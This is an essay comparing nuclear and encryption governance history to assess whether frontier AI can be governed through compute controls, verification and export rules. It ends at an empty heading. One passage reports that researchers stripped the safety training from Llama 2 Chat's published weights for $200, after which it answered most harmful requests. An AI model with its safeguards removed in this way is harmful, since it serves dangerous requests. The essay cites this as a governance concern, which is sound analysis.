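# Optimistic and pessimistic verdicts on the governability of advanced AI

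## What it means to call a technology governable

AI governance covers the laws, norms and institutions through which societies try to shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. A central dispute is whether governments can control frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some researchers hold that governments can control who builds these models and what people do with them, while others expect the technology to spread whatever governments decide. Both camps argue largely from the history of earlier technologies, and they agree on most of that history but draw opposite conclusions from it. Analysts have likened AI to more than fifty things, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials, but nuclear weapons appear to have become the dominant comparison, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). Encryption, the mathematics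 of keeping messages secret, is a common counterexample.

### Two readings of one history

On the optimistic reading, governments can govern frontier AI because it depends on scarce, concentrated and visible inputs, as nuclear technology does. The main statement of this case is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. The paper starts from compute, the computing power that specialized chips supply for training and running AI models. Unlike data, algorithms and finished models, which are easy to share, chips are physical goods, and very few firms can make the best ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of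 exporting states, has a harder job because each of the dual-use goods it monitors has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) also stresses that bombs and AI models both require finite physical inputs, though it otherwise finds the two technologies more different than alike.

On the pessimistic reading, advanced AI resists governance because, like encryption, it is easy to copy, commercially valuable and hard to verify. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, whom Sastry and colleagues quote to disagree with, argue that nuclear weapons were physical objects an adversary could count, whereas AI is digital. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control an input that others can't get elsewhere. They argue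 that AI has no such input. Smugglers have reportedly moved advanced chips into China on a large scale, a few firms' dominance of chipmaking is temporary, and companies profit from spreading their models widely. Their pessimism is limited, because they reject nuclear-style control but still expect AI governance to succeed if governments work through standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

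The two sides agree on more facts than their conclusions suggest. Sastry and colleagues themselves cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm as a warning about trying to govern AI by controlling algorithms.

### How developers make a frontier model, and how others copy it

Building a frontier model takes a large industrial plant, but copying the finished model takes almost no resources. Much of the dispute over governability is about which of these facts matters more.

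The process begins with chips, which data-center operators link by the thousands or tens of thousands into a cluster, with the networking, cooling and electricity to match. Sastry and colleagues estimate that the type of site that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, probably had a power capacity above 100 megawatts. The developer uses the cluster for a training run, in which the model processes vast amounts of text and other data while software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Engineers count the arithmetic operations in the run, which gives regulators something to measure. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In early 2024, that much computing cost at least $100 million to rent.

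Training produces a set of weights, which is a computer file. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and running one copy takes far less compute than training the model did. Engineers can often compress a model to run on more ordinary hardware. They can also retrain it cheaply, including in ways that make it less safe. A company serving millions of users still needs enormous data centers, and most AI compute goes to running models because so many people use them at once. A regulator can therefore see a large AI service about as easily as a large training run, but can't see a small user running a private copy.

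Sastry and colleagues rated each input to training, and the trained model itself, by how easily outsiders can detect it, how easily its holder can exclude others from it, how easily anyone can measure it, and how few suppliers control it.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
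| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements, but few writers on either side would dispute the contrast between the compute and trained-model columns.

For a regulator, the contrast makes training and running two separate problems. Training happens at a limited number of large sites, before any copy of the model exists. Running can happen almost anywhere, including on the machines of people who stole the model or, if it is open-weight, downloaded the weights its developer published. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on deployment alone cannot prevent the worst harms, because regulators would miss too many copies and some harms don't depend on the size of the deployment. One user on one machine might obtain the design of a new pathogen, which could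 then circulate without the model. They therefore argue for acting earlier, at the stage of chips and training.

The same asymmetry limits the nuclear comparison. The paper compares a chip processing data to a centrifuge enriching uranium, and a data center to an enrichment plant. But someone with a published bomb design still needs fissile material, whereas published weights let a moderately skilled person skip the expensive step. Sastry and colleagues concede that this has no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation. Christopher LaRoche and Ankit Panda, two critics of the analogy whom Gibbons quotes, make nearly the same observation. Both sides accept this weakness but disagree about how much it undermines the optimistic case.

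### A matter of degree, and four questions

Governability is how far rules can, in practice, change who builds, holds or uses a technology and how they do so. It comes in degrees, so a rule that keeps most actors from obtaining a dangerous capability for three years has partly governed it, even if everyone has it in the fourth.

Writers who treat governability as a yes-or-no question can agree on the facts and still contradict each other. Sastry and colleagues expect progress in hardware and algorithms to erode controls on compute, so the controls may only delay people's access to a capability, not prevent it. Horowitz and Kahn make nearly the same forecast about export controls, which they think provide some time before competitors catch up. Sastry and colleagues value that time because society can use it to prepare defenses, while Horowitz and Kahn consider it inadequate compared with a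 complete lockdown.

Physics does not fix how governable a technology is. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, points out that most proliferation crises were disputes over where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay. States settled it by negotiation and adopted the instruments they could agree on, not the most foolproof ones available. She therefore disputes the common claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a hard line between the two uses. Whether governments *should* use such power is a separate issue. Lawfare argues for controls on compute but warns that they could also entrench authoritarian regimes and that "some things are better ungoverned."

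Verdicts on AI's governability tend to merge four questions: what the rules govern, who imposes them, what they are meant to achieve, and how to judge whether they succeed.

Calling AI governable might mean that its chips, training runs, weights or uses can be controlled, so an optimist about chips and a pessimist about weights need not disagree. Someone could likewise accept most of what Sastry and colleagues and Horowitz and Kahn argue. Sastry and colleagues mostly defend control of chips and large training runs, and they exclude small-scale computing from their proposals. Horowitz and Kahn mostly argue against the idea of stopping the spread of models, and they recommend governing uses through the agencies that already oversee consumer products, bank loans and weapons testing.

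The governing party might be one state, a few, or all of them. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026, written with James McKeon) criticizes AI writers for conflating two nuclear practices that have little in common. IAEA inspectors work inside a state to check that its civilian program stays civilian. Arms control verification lets rival states check each other's compliance with an agreement, sometimes by intrusive inspection and sometimes entirely from a distance. A government's ability to make its own cloud companies report large training runs doesn't show whether a rival state would let foreigners examine its data centers. Panda adds that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were more political than technical. In the podcast discussion *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than creating an international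 framework.

The aim of governance matters as much. Governments might want to delay a capability, impose safety standards or ban something outright, and how much verification (checking whether a party keeps to an agreement) they need depends on which they choose. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a modest bargain in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size. Each would get warning of the other's activity, and both could continue development. This is weaker than a cap on capability, and Daley thinks it plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly.

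His historical example is the test-ban talks of 1963. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept, not on a seismologist's calculation. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty that states signed later that year left out underground tests, which required intrusive inspection. Nuclear testing in 1963 was therefore governable above ground but not, on the terms then available, below ground.

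### How the measure of success changes the verdict

The verdict on nuclear weapons also depends heavily on the standard used. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, reports that President Kennedy predicted that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. It adds that dozens of states have been able to make or acquire them, but only ten have done so, and one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

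The governance of nuclear weapons looks like one of the great successes of technology governance if judged by how far the weapons spread or whether anyone used them, but it looks like a failure if judged by disarmament. Vermeer notes that the risk of nuclear conflict remains and that established nuclear powers keep modernizing their stockpiles. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more strategic weapons.

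Even the favorable measures can overstate how well governance worked. Kennedy's figure was a forecast, and crediting the rules with the whole gap between 25 states and ten assumes that the forecast would otherwise have come true. Deterrence or luck may explain part of the long record of non-use. The definition of failure can also affect the result. Vermeer defines a governance failure as an outcome that people broadly consider adverse and that results from a breach of existing controls. A disaster that no rule addressed would not count, so this definition favors regimes with few rules.

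Vermeer's verdict on AI depends on how the technology turns out. If advanced AI poses serious and broad risks, needs substantial resources and relies on physical assets that governments can monitor, a nuclear-style international structure may suit it. If it poses great risks but is widely accessible, genetic engineering is the better guide, and if it poses little risk, the internet is. This position is sensible, and it moves the argument from history to which of these descriptions fits AI and for how long.

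### What researchers use the nuclear comparison for

The phrase "the nuclear analogy" covers a varied literature. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that draw lessons about AI from the nuclear domain and sorts them into four problem areas.

- **Early development of a transformative technology.** These works study the years around the first atomic bomb, including whether secrecy can hold. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, which Toby Ord takes as a reason not to put off AI safety work until powerful systems are close.
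- **International security and strategy.** Here the subjects are races, deterrence and the control of key inputs such as chips.
- **International institutions and agreements.** Many of these works discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of them stress the limits of that model.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** Researchers look to nuclear power for methods of risk management, liability rules and incident reporting.

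Hatz describes the work on domestic regulation as quite optimistic, while the work on international institutions is much more guarded. Both groups of researchers can draw on nuclear history, so the difference probably comes in good part from the questions they ask, and in particular from who would do the governing.

Her central finding is that authors use the comparison for several purposes besides copying an institution. Some borrow concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter one another from seizing AI dominance by threatening to attack the infrastructure it would need. Others look for warnings, above all in the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as a scheme to preserve American dominance. Still others use the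 history to widen the range of policies that people will discuss. An international monopoly over compute sounds less outlandish because statesmen once seriously considered one over dangerous nuclear activities.

Hatz argues that critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear technology miss much of the analogy's value. She is right when the analogy is a source of concepts, warnings or imagination, because a difference can itself be instructive. But her defense does not extend to prediction, because inferring from the nuclear record that governments *can* govern AI requires the two technologies to be alike in whatever made nuclear control work. Her sample of works also leans toward authors who found the comparison useful, since she left out those that made no explicit recommendations for AI governance or reducing AI risk.

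### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on the dispute, and they are useful for different questions. The history of a single technology can show in detail how control worked or broke down, and it can prove that an outcome is possible, but one case is little guide to how often to expect that outcome. Comparisons across many technologies can identify conditions that tend to accompany success, but the results depend heavily on which cases the researcher chose and how she scored them.

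Experiments on how people draw lessons from history can show whether the analogy someone starts from shapes the policy they favor, which matters a great deal in a field that relies on analogies. Measurements of AI itself, such as who owns the chips and how long open-weight models take to match frontier models, can show whether today's AI has the traits that either reading attributes to it, but not whether it will keep them.

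The policy record from 2022 to 2026 comes closest to a direct test, because governments tried to restrict chips and regulate developers. But the record is short, and many other things changed in the same years. Analysts use strategic models to work out what states or companies would do given certain incentives. These models can explain why an agreement might fail even when everyone could verify it, but their conclusions depend on the assumption that states and companies really have those incentives.

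## The nuclear record and the case for optimism

A nuclear bomb needs a small amount of fissile material, which is very hard to make, and most nuclear control consists of tracking that material. It is either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, so a plant has to concentrate it, usually with centrifuges, in a process called enrichment. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a chemical plant must separate it from the spent fuel. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that making fissile material is the hardest step toward a bomb, while designing and assembling the weapon is relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track.

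Centrifuges that make fuel for power stations can also make weapons-grade uranium if operators rearrange them. Banning centrifuges would mean giving up much of nuclear power, so inspectors have to track the nuclear material instead.

### How inspectors account for the material

The IAEA does this through a kind of bookkeeping called safeguards. Each state reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors visit the declared sites to count and weigh containers, take radiation readings and collect samples for laboratories. They check buildings against the floor plans on file, and seal stored material or leave cameras running so that they don't have to recount everything on each visit. They aim to notice missing material before the state could make it into a weapon, so they return every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material.

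The agency measures nuclear material against a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think a bomb could take only an eighth to a half of these amounts.

Inspectors can't measure every container precisely, so they sample. If a state has taken a little material from 5% of a very large number of containers, an inspector who measures *n* containers at random misses the theft with probability 0.95<sup>n</sup>. Measuring 45 therefore gives a 90% chance of catching it, and measuring another 45 raises the chance only to 99%. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA accepts a 90 to 95% chance. Its whole verification budget in 2022 was about $150 million.

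Countries' reports on their nuclear material are useful even when they are false, because inspectors can disprove detailed claims more easily than vague ones. The first inspections in North Korea found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had reported.

Nuclear safeguards failed worst at sites that states had not declared. Until the 1990s, inspectors checked almost nothing but declared sites. Iraq ran a secret weapons program in buildings next to some of them and came close to a bomb before its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed it. Libya, Syria and Iran also built secret facilities that the original safeguards missed. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which states declare more and inspectors can ask to visit nearly any location and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency still learns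 of suspect places mainly through tips from national intelligence services. It can suspend its assistance or a member's privileges, but these are weak deterrents. It reports serious cases to the UN Security Council, where governments decide what to do.

Baker finds that no state has acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that none is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a safeguarded site. This record is impressive, but it is weak evidence that the newer safeguards under the Additional Protocol deter cheating, because it would look much the same if few states had tried to cheat. Of the seven states that pursued weapons while bound by the treaty not to, only Iran did so under an Additional Protocol. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three Iranian sites but did not establish what had happened there.

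### The plan that failed and the bargain that held

Governments first tried a far more ambitious approach, international control of the nuclear industry itself. In March 1946 a US government committee, advised by a group under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority to own or run the industry's dangerous parts, starting with the uranium mines. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, toughened it before presenting it that June. Under his version, violators would face certain punishment, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working.

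The Soviet Union had no bomb but was building one. Under the Baruch Plan it would have had to stop, admit foreign inspectors and trust a body in which the Americans could expect a friendly majority, while the United States kept its monopoly for an unspecified time. The essay *you need to know about the baruch plan* describes the American side of the deal as a "pinky promise". Within days the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order by banning the weapons first and introducing controls later. The talks had effectively failed by the end of the year, although diplomats kept negotiating until the first Soviet test in 1949.

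Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the failure had more than enough causes. The two powers had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had grown since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the US administration had itself lost hope in the plan. They also warn that historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, so Soviet motives are less certain than the sequence of events.

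This episode is awkward for the optimistic reading because a scarce input evidently isn't enough to make control succeed. Fissile material was at least as scarce in 1946 as in 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, yet the first attempt at control failed and the second largely succeeded.

One large difference between the schemes was what they required of states that already had the bomb. The treaty recognized five such states and let them keep their weapons. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards. In return, they received a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Nearly every state joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, North Korea left, and all four built weapons.

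Both concessions have caused trouble. Sharing civilian technology spreads skills and equipment useful for weapons. Vermeer notes that Atoms for Peace, the American sharing program that began in 1953, probably sped up proliferation, though it also produced much of the later control system. The promise of disarmament remains unfulfilled.

### From uranium to chips

The optimistic reading puts chips in the place of uranium. The argument that Sastry and colleagues make for it has four steps.

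1. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips.
2. Only a few firms can make those chips.
3. The chips sit together in large, visible data centers.
4. Governments can therefore count the chips and withhold them.

Strong evidence links chips to capability. Models have improved predictably as developers used more compute, and the compute behind the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2010 to the early 2020s. The first groups to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had either plenty of compute or large grants from organizations that did.

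One objection is that better algorithms let developers reach any given level of ability with less compute each year. Sastry and colleagues reply that while matching GPT-4 gets cheaper, building the best model of the day gets more expensive, so a few identifiable companies will go on building it. This is a good reply as long as larger training runs keep producing better models, but it doesn't address specialized models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took about a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute, and Sastry and colleagues concede that controls on chips can't reliably cover a dangerous model of that size.

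The concentration of chipmaking is the least disputed premise, at least for now. Besides the Taiwanese and Dutch bottlenecks, a single American company, Nvidia, had more than 90% of the market for designing data-center AI chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. The machines that print the most advanced chips took decades and billions of dollars to develop. AI data-center chips were also only about one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022, so a regulator could control them without restricting phones and laptops. But withholding chips gives other countries a reason to build their own supply chain. Sastry and colleagues think this would be extremely hard, but over time it could produce a wholly separate supply chain, and the governments that withheld chips would then lose this means of control.

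### Counting chips that emit no radiation

A cluster of 20,000 high-end chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and in 2023 the world had only around 140 data centers in the largest class, above 100 megawatts. Large data centers need permits and grid connections, and most are easy to find in satellite images. A determined government could still hide one underground or inside a factory. Developers may also learn to spread a training run over many smaller sites.

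Smuggled chips are harder to find than smuggled uranium because they emit no radiation. A detector at a port won't pick them up, and swabbing a wall won't show that they were once in the room. Baker lists this among the main differences between the two cases, and Sastry and colleagues agree that inspectors couldn't simply reuse nuclear methods.

Optimists reply that counting can start at the factory. Unlike uranium, which comes from many mines, the best chips come from a handful of plants, so a registry could record each chip as it leaves and track it to a data center, much as the IAEA tracks fuel assemblies by serial number. American and Soviet inspectors also verified missile limits mainly by counting and measuring the missiles, without relying on radiation. This approach would address the objection for new chips if the countries with the factories cooperate. It is weaker for chips that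 have already left the factory, because nobody recorded them in this way.

Counting chips also doesn't show what they compute. Making weapons-grade uranium in a centrifuge hall leaves physical evidence, but a data center can train a forbidden model one week and run a weather forecast the next. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the related point that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements any trained expert can check against an objective standard, while nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious problem for a treaty that limits models' capabilities. Limiting the size of training runs instead would avoid much of the problem, but it would mean regulating size as a stand-in for danger.

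Baker proposes that chips keep a tamper-evident log of their activity. Inspectors could check the log against the rules without seeing the developer's code or data. In 2023, researchers had only begun to work out how to do this.

### Copied weights and private owners

Withholding chips works well in that whoever holds a chip can unplug it or refuse to rent it out, and two people can't use the same computing time. Neither is true of a model's weights. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers needed only $200 and one chip to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published. The altered model answered most harmful requests.

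Chip controls can't recover a model that has escaped, so the optimists want to act before release and use the strongest models to prepare defenses in the time gained. The plan's value depends on how far the copies lag behind and how well society uses that time.

Another objection concerns ownership. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that states controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private firms lead AI and would push it forward whatever governments did. But much of the nuclear industry is now private too, and safeguards cover it. Governments order the companies to keep accounts, and the IAEA checks those accounts. Companies worried about industrial espionage, but the IAEA reported in 1998 that it knew of no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970.

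Private ownership alone is therefore a weak objection, but commercial value is a stronger one. In the 1940s nobody knew whether atomic energy would make money, so strict controls meant little lost business. AI is already a major industry, and delays and inspections cost money for companies that can lobby against them. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute could have economic costs. They would limit the controls to industrial-scale computing, which would spare most businesses but still affect frontier developers.

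### Baker's claim that verification could be manageable

Baker argues that certain preparations would make the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on AI training "manageable". By this he means that states adopted some nuclear verification system that faced a similar or greater difficulty, and it worked. He considers only rules on training with industrial-scale numbers of specialized chips, and he sets aside whether states would agree to them, so his conclusion is narrower than a prediction that AI treaties will work.

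Baker uses the record of nuclear negotiations to identify the difficulties of inspecting AI data centers. The hardest is probably secrecy, since inspectors might steal data or software. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, and under New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors counted warheads beneath soft covers that hid their design. By Baker's rough calculations, AI inspections would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear safeguards. The lack of legal precedent is another obstacle, but nuclear safeguards also started small. They covered only research reactors at first, then all declared facilities, and then undeclared ones after Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered.

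He has substantial preparations in mind. Engineers would need affordable ways to verify what chips have done without exposing secrets, and governments would need to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could expand quickly after a shock.

Baker's conclusion should be discounted somewhat for two reasons. First, much of the difficulty now lies in the preparations, and the most important of these is an invention that did not exist when he wrote. Second, each difficulty was manageable in some nuclear system, but no single system managed them all. The IAEA did detailed accounting in civilian plants, mostly in countries without nuclear weapons, while the superpowers let rivals near their missiles under small annual quotas of inspections. An AI treaty between the United States and China might need both the thoroughness of the IAEA's accounting and the superpowers' tolerance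 for inspection by rivals. Still, Baker usefully shows that people who call verification of AI hopeless often have in mind problems that governments have already solved once.

The most defensible recent version of the argument, Daley's 2026 proposal, is less demanding. The two countries would announce large training runs in advance. Verification would have to be good enough to catch a very large undeclared run, but no one would have to judge what the resulting model can do.

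### The countries that already have the bomb

The nuclear regime has not disarmed the leading nuclear powers. This is a problem for the analogy with AI, because the countries and companies that worry people most are the ones in the lead, and a regime modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would bind everyone except them.

Optimists answer that the leaders did accept limits, through a separate series of treaties. The SALT agreements of the 1970s capped American and Soviet missiles and relied on satellites for verification because Moscow refused inspectors. Later treaties added inspections and deep cuts. *Cold War to Code War*, a hopeful account of this history by the advocacy group ControlAI, presents SALT as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of survival and argues that it made the later cuts possible. Baker finds a single allegation of serious secret cheating under the three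 treaties with extensive inspections, an American charge that Russia had tested a banned intermediate-range missile.

But countries may have to give up more to limit AI than they did to limit warheads. Once a country is sure that it could retaliate after a surprise attack, more warheads add little, so it loses little by accepting a ceiling. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point at which further advances in AI stop adding much strategic value. If they are right, the leaders in AI would lose more under a cap, and each would have more to gain from cheating.

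These treaties have also ended or weakened. The United States left the intermediate-range missile treaty in 2019 over the Russian missile. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian long-range arsenals, expired in February 2026, and its inspections had stopped in 2020. In May 2026 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their review conference in deadlock over Iran. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, compares this with the 2015 and 2022 conferences, each also blocked by a single regional dispute. Six months later Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found the members divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the original bargain.

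A failed conference doesn't cancel the treaty, and its safeguards obligations remain in force. The regime's tracking of a scarce input, which optimists about chips borrow most directly, has so far outlasted its limits on the great powers. The missile treaties failed because governments stopped wanting them or stopped trusting each other enough to keep them, not because the physics changed or inspectors couldn't count the weapons. The nuclear record therefore still supports the claim that a scarce and countable input makes control *possible*, but it gives much less support to the idea that control will last once the leading powers fall out.

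How discouraging this is depends on the goal. New START capped the arsenals of two hostile states for fifteen years. That is short for anyone who wants a permanent solution for AI, but it is a very long time in the field, and Sastry and colleagues mostly want time to prepare.

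## The encryption record and the case for pessimism

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s the US government had a near monopoly on strong encryption at home, mostly because few people outside it had any use for it. Then businesses began to link their computers, and in 1976 the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. The government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption, but by 2000 it had mostly given up. Pessimists about governing AI draw heavily on this defeat.

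### Why the length of a key matters

A key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits. An attacker who knows the scrambling method can try every possible key until readable text appears. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number.

From 1992 to late 1996, 40 bits was the longest key that American companies could easily export in mass-market software. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit message in eight days on a single $83,000 computer, according to the National Research Council's congressionally ordered study, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The machine tested about 830,000 keys a second, fast enough to try every 40-bit key in 15 days. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would take about 2,750 years, and trying every 128-bit key would take far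 longer than the age of the universe.

Longer keys cost a software company very little. The government was therefore trying to control a small software change that needed no rare material or special factory. The committee found no technical analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought the number was probably a political compromise.

### From munitions to ordinary exports

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, first tried to restrain researchers. It asked the National Science Foundation to stop funding work on cryptography, and conference organizers received a warning that their event would break arms-export rules. But *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019) points out that the NSA had no law to rely on like the one that covered atomic research. By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying the export rules to publications was unconstitutional.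 The agency did better by negotiating. Academics agreed to submit papers for voluntary review, and by 1982 they had sent in 25 without mishap.

The government could control encryption products more easily than papers. The law classed encryption as a munition, so most foreign sales needed State Department approval. In 1992 the government agreed to treat mass-market programs with 40-bit keys more leniently. Banks and the foreign branches of American companies could usually get stronger encryption.

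In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and in 1993 the US Customs Service began investigating whether this was an illegal export. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason.

Also in 1993, the White House proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip, which would give telephones strong encryption while the government kept a copy of each chip's key, an arrangement known as key escrow. Two agencies would each store half of the key and release it to investigators who had legal authority. Using the chip was voluntary, but officials hoped that large government purchases would make it the standard. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that only two of the 320 public comments on the plan were favorable. In 1994 Matt Blaze,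 a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while blocking the part that let investigators in.

Officials then tried to extend escrow to software, with private companies holding the keys. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they promised to add a way to recover keys. The next month President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list. But the plan needed other countries to adopt similar systems, and in 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it, while the European Commission rejected it. The government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products in 1998. In September 1999 it announced that it would end nearly all export limits on retail encryption, and it issued the new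 rules in January 2000.

### What the controls achieved

The National Research Council concluded that the controls were meant mainly to delay the spread of encryption and to let the government watch and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually spread, so its spread does not by itself make the controls a failure.

The committee judged that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in delaying the spread of encryption. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign companies sold general software with encryption built in. Critics pointed to a survey that had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. Most were separate security programs, which are less convenient and less widely used, and some were poor, such as a British product that accepted single-character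 keys.

The size of the delay is uncertain. Few Americans used encryption even though they could legally buy any kind, so lack of interest probably explains some of the slow uptake abroad. The controls did little against determined users. Major powers wrote their own encryption, and the committee estimated that hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download a strong program from the internet.

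The export controls also harmed Americans. Netscape sold a web browser with strong encryption in American shops, but limited the version on its website to 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it. Most American users downloaded the weaker version because it was more convenient. American companies also lost foreign sales, though nobody knows how many. Kehl and colleagues cite a 1998 forecast of $35 billion to $95 billion in losses over five years, but the forecast could not be properly tested because the government lifted most of the controls before the five years were up. Vermeer is more cautious and finds "some evidence" of significant harm to the software industry.

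Some of the damage outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many phones and websites fall back on the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, which engineers had never fully removed. Vermeer reports that weakening encryption for export also contributed to flaws discovered in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard that emergency services use.

### Why the government gave up

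There are four competing explanations for why key escrow ended: software was too easy to copy, companies wanted foreign sales, courts turned against the rules, and people stopped trusting the government. The best evidence comes from *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, for which Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven officials, executives, activists and researchers from the period. They conclude that industry's fear of losing foreign markets was decisive.

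PGP is the obvious example of how easily encryption software can be copied, but most of the people asked about it thought it had little influence on policy. It was too hard for ordinary people to use. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer in the early 1990s, thought the agency would happily have let amateurs write encryption software if large companies had stayed out, because it expected amateurs to make mistakes it could exploit.

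The court rulings were mixed. In 1996 a federal judge in California held that computer code was speech protected by the First Amendment. Another judge dismissed a challenge from Philip Karn, an engineer who could legally export a printed book of encryption code but not a floppy disk with the same code. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House's encryption committee, recalled that its policy papers never treated the cases as important. One NSA official disagreed and said the rulings were the main driver of policy.

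Vermeer puts more weight on trust. Controls worked reasonably well in the early 1980s, when the NSA had persuaded academics and companies that some review was legitimate, but failed once that consensus broke down.

Jarvis and Martin make a good case for crediting commercial pressure with the end of key escrow in about 1997, but the main export limits lasted until 2000. Their evidence is also limited, because only about a fifth of the people they approached agreed to talk, and those who did were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier in which their reputations were at stake. Kehl and colleagues give activists more of the credit, but they wrote as advocates in a new fight over encryption.

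The explanations also overlap, since easy copying and distrust probably mattered mainly because they threatened sales. Foreign companies could build their own encryption products from published American designs, which lent credibility to industry's main argument that customers would go elsewhere. Distrust supported the same argument, because few foreign buyers would want a product whose keys were available to Washington.

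Companies didn't oppose every restriction, however. AT&T agreed to put the Clipper chip in its phones, and more than fifty companies later joined an alliance to develop key recovery after the government offered them easier exports. Some may never have meant to follow through. Still, their behavior suggests industry mainly resisted rules that closed off markets.

The government also kept more power than the end of the controls would suggest. According to documents that former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, the NSA had secretly worked to weaken encryption standards and commercial products. Jarvis and Martin think the agency's public defeat may have led it to invest more in covert access. Covert access preserved some of its ability to read messages but gave the government no control over who could use encryption.

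### Applying the lesson to AI

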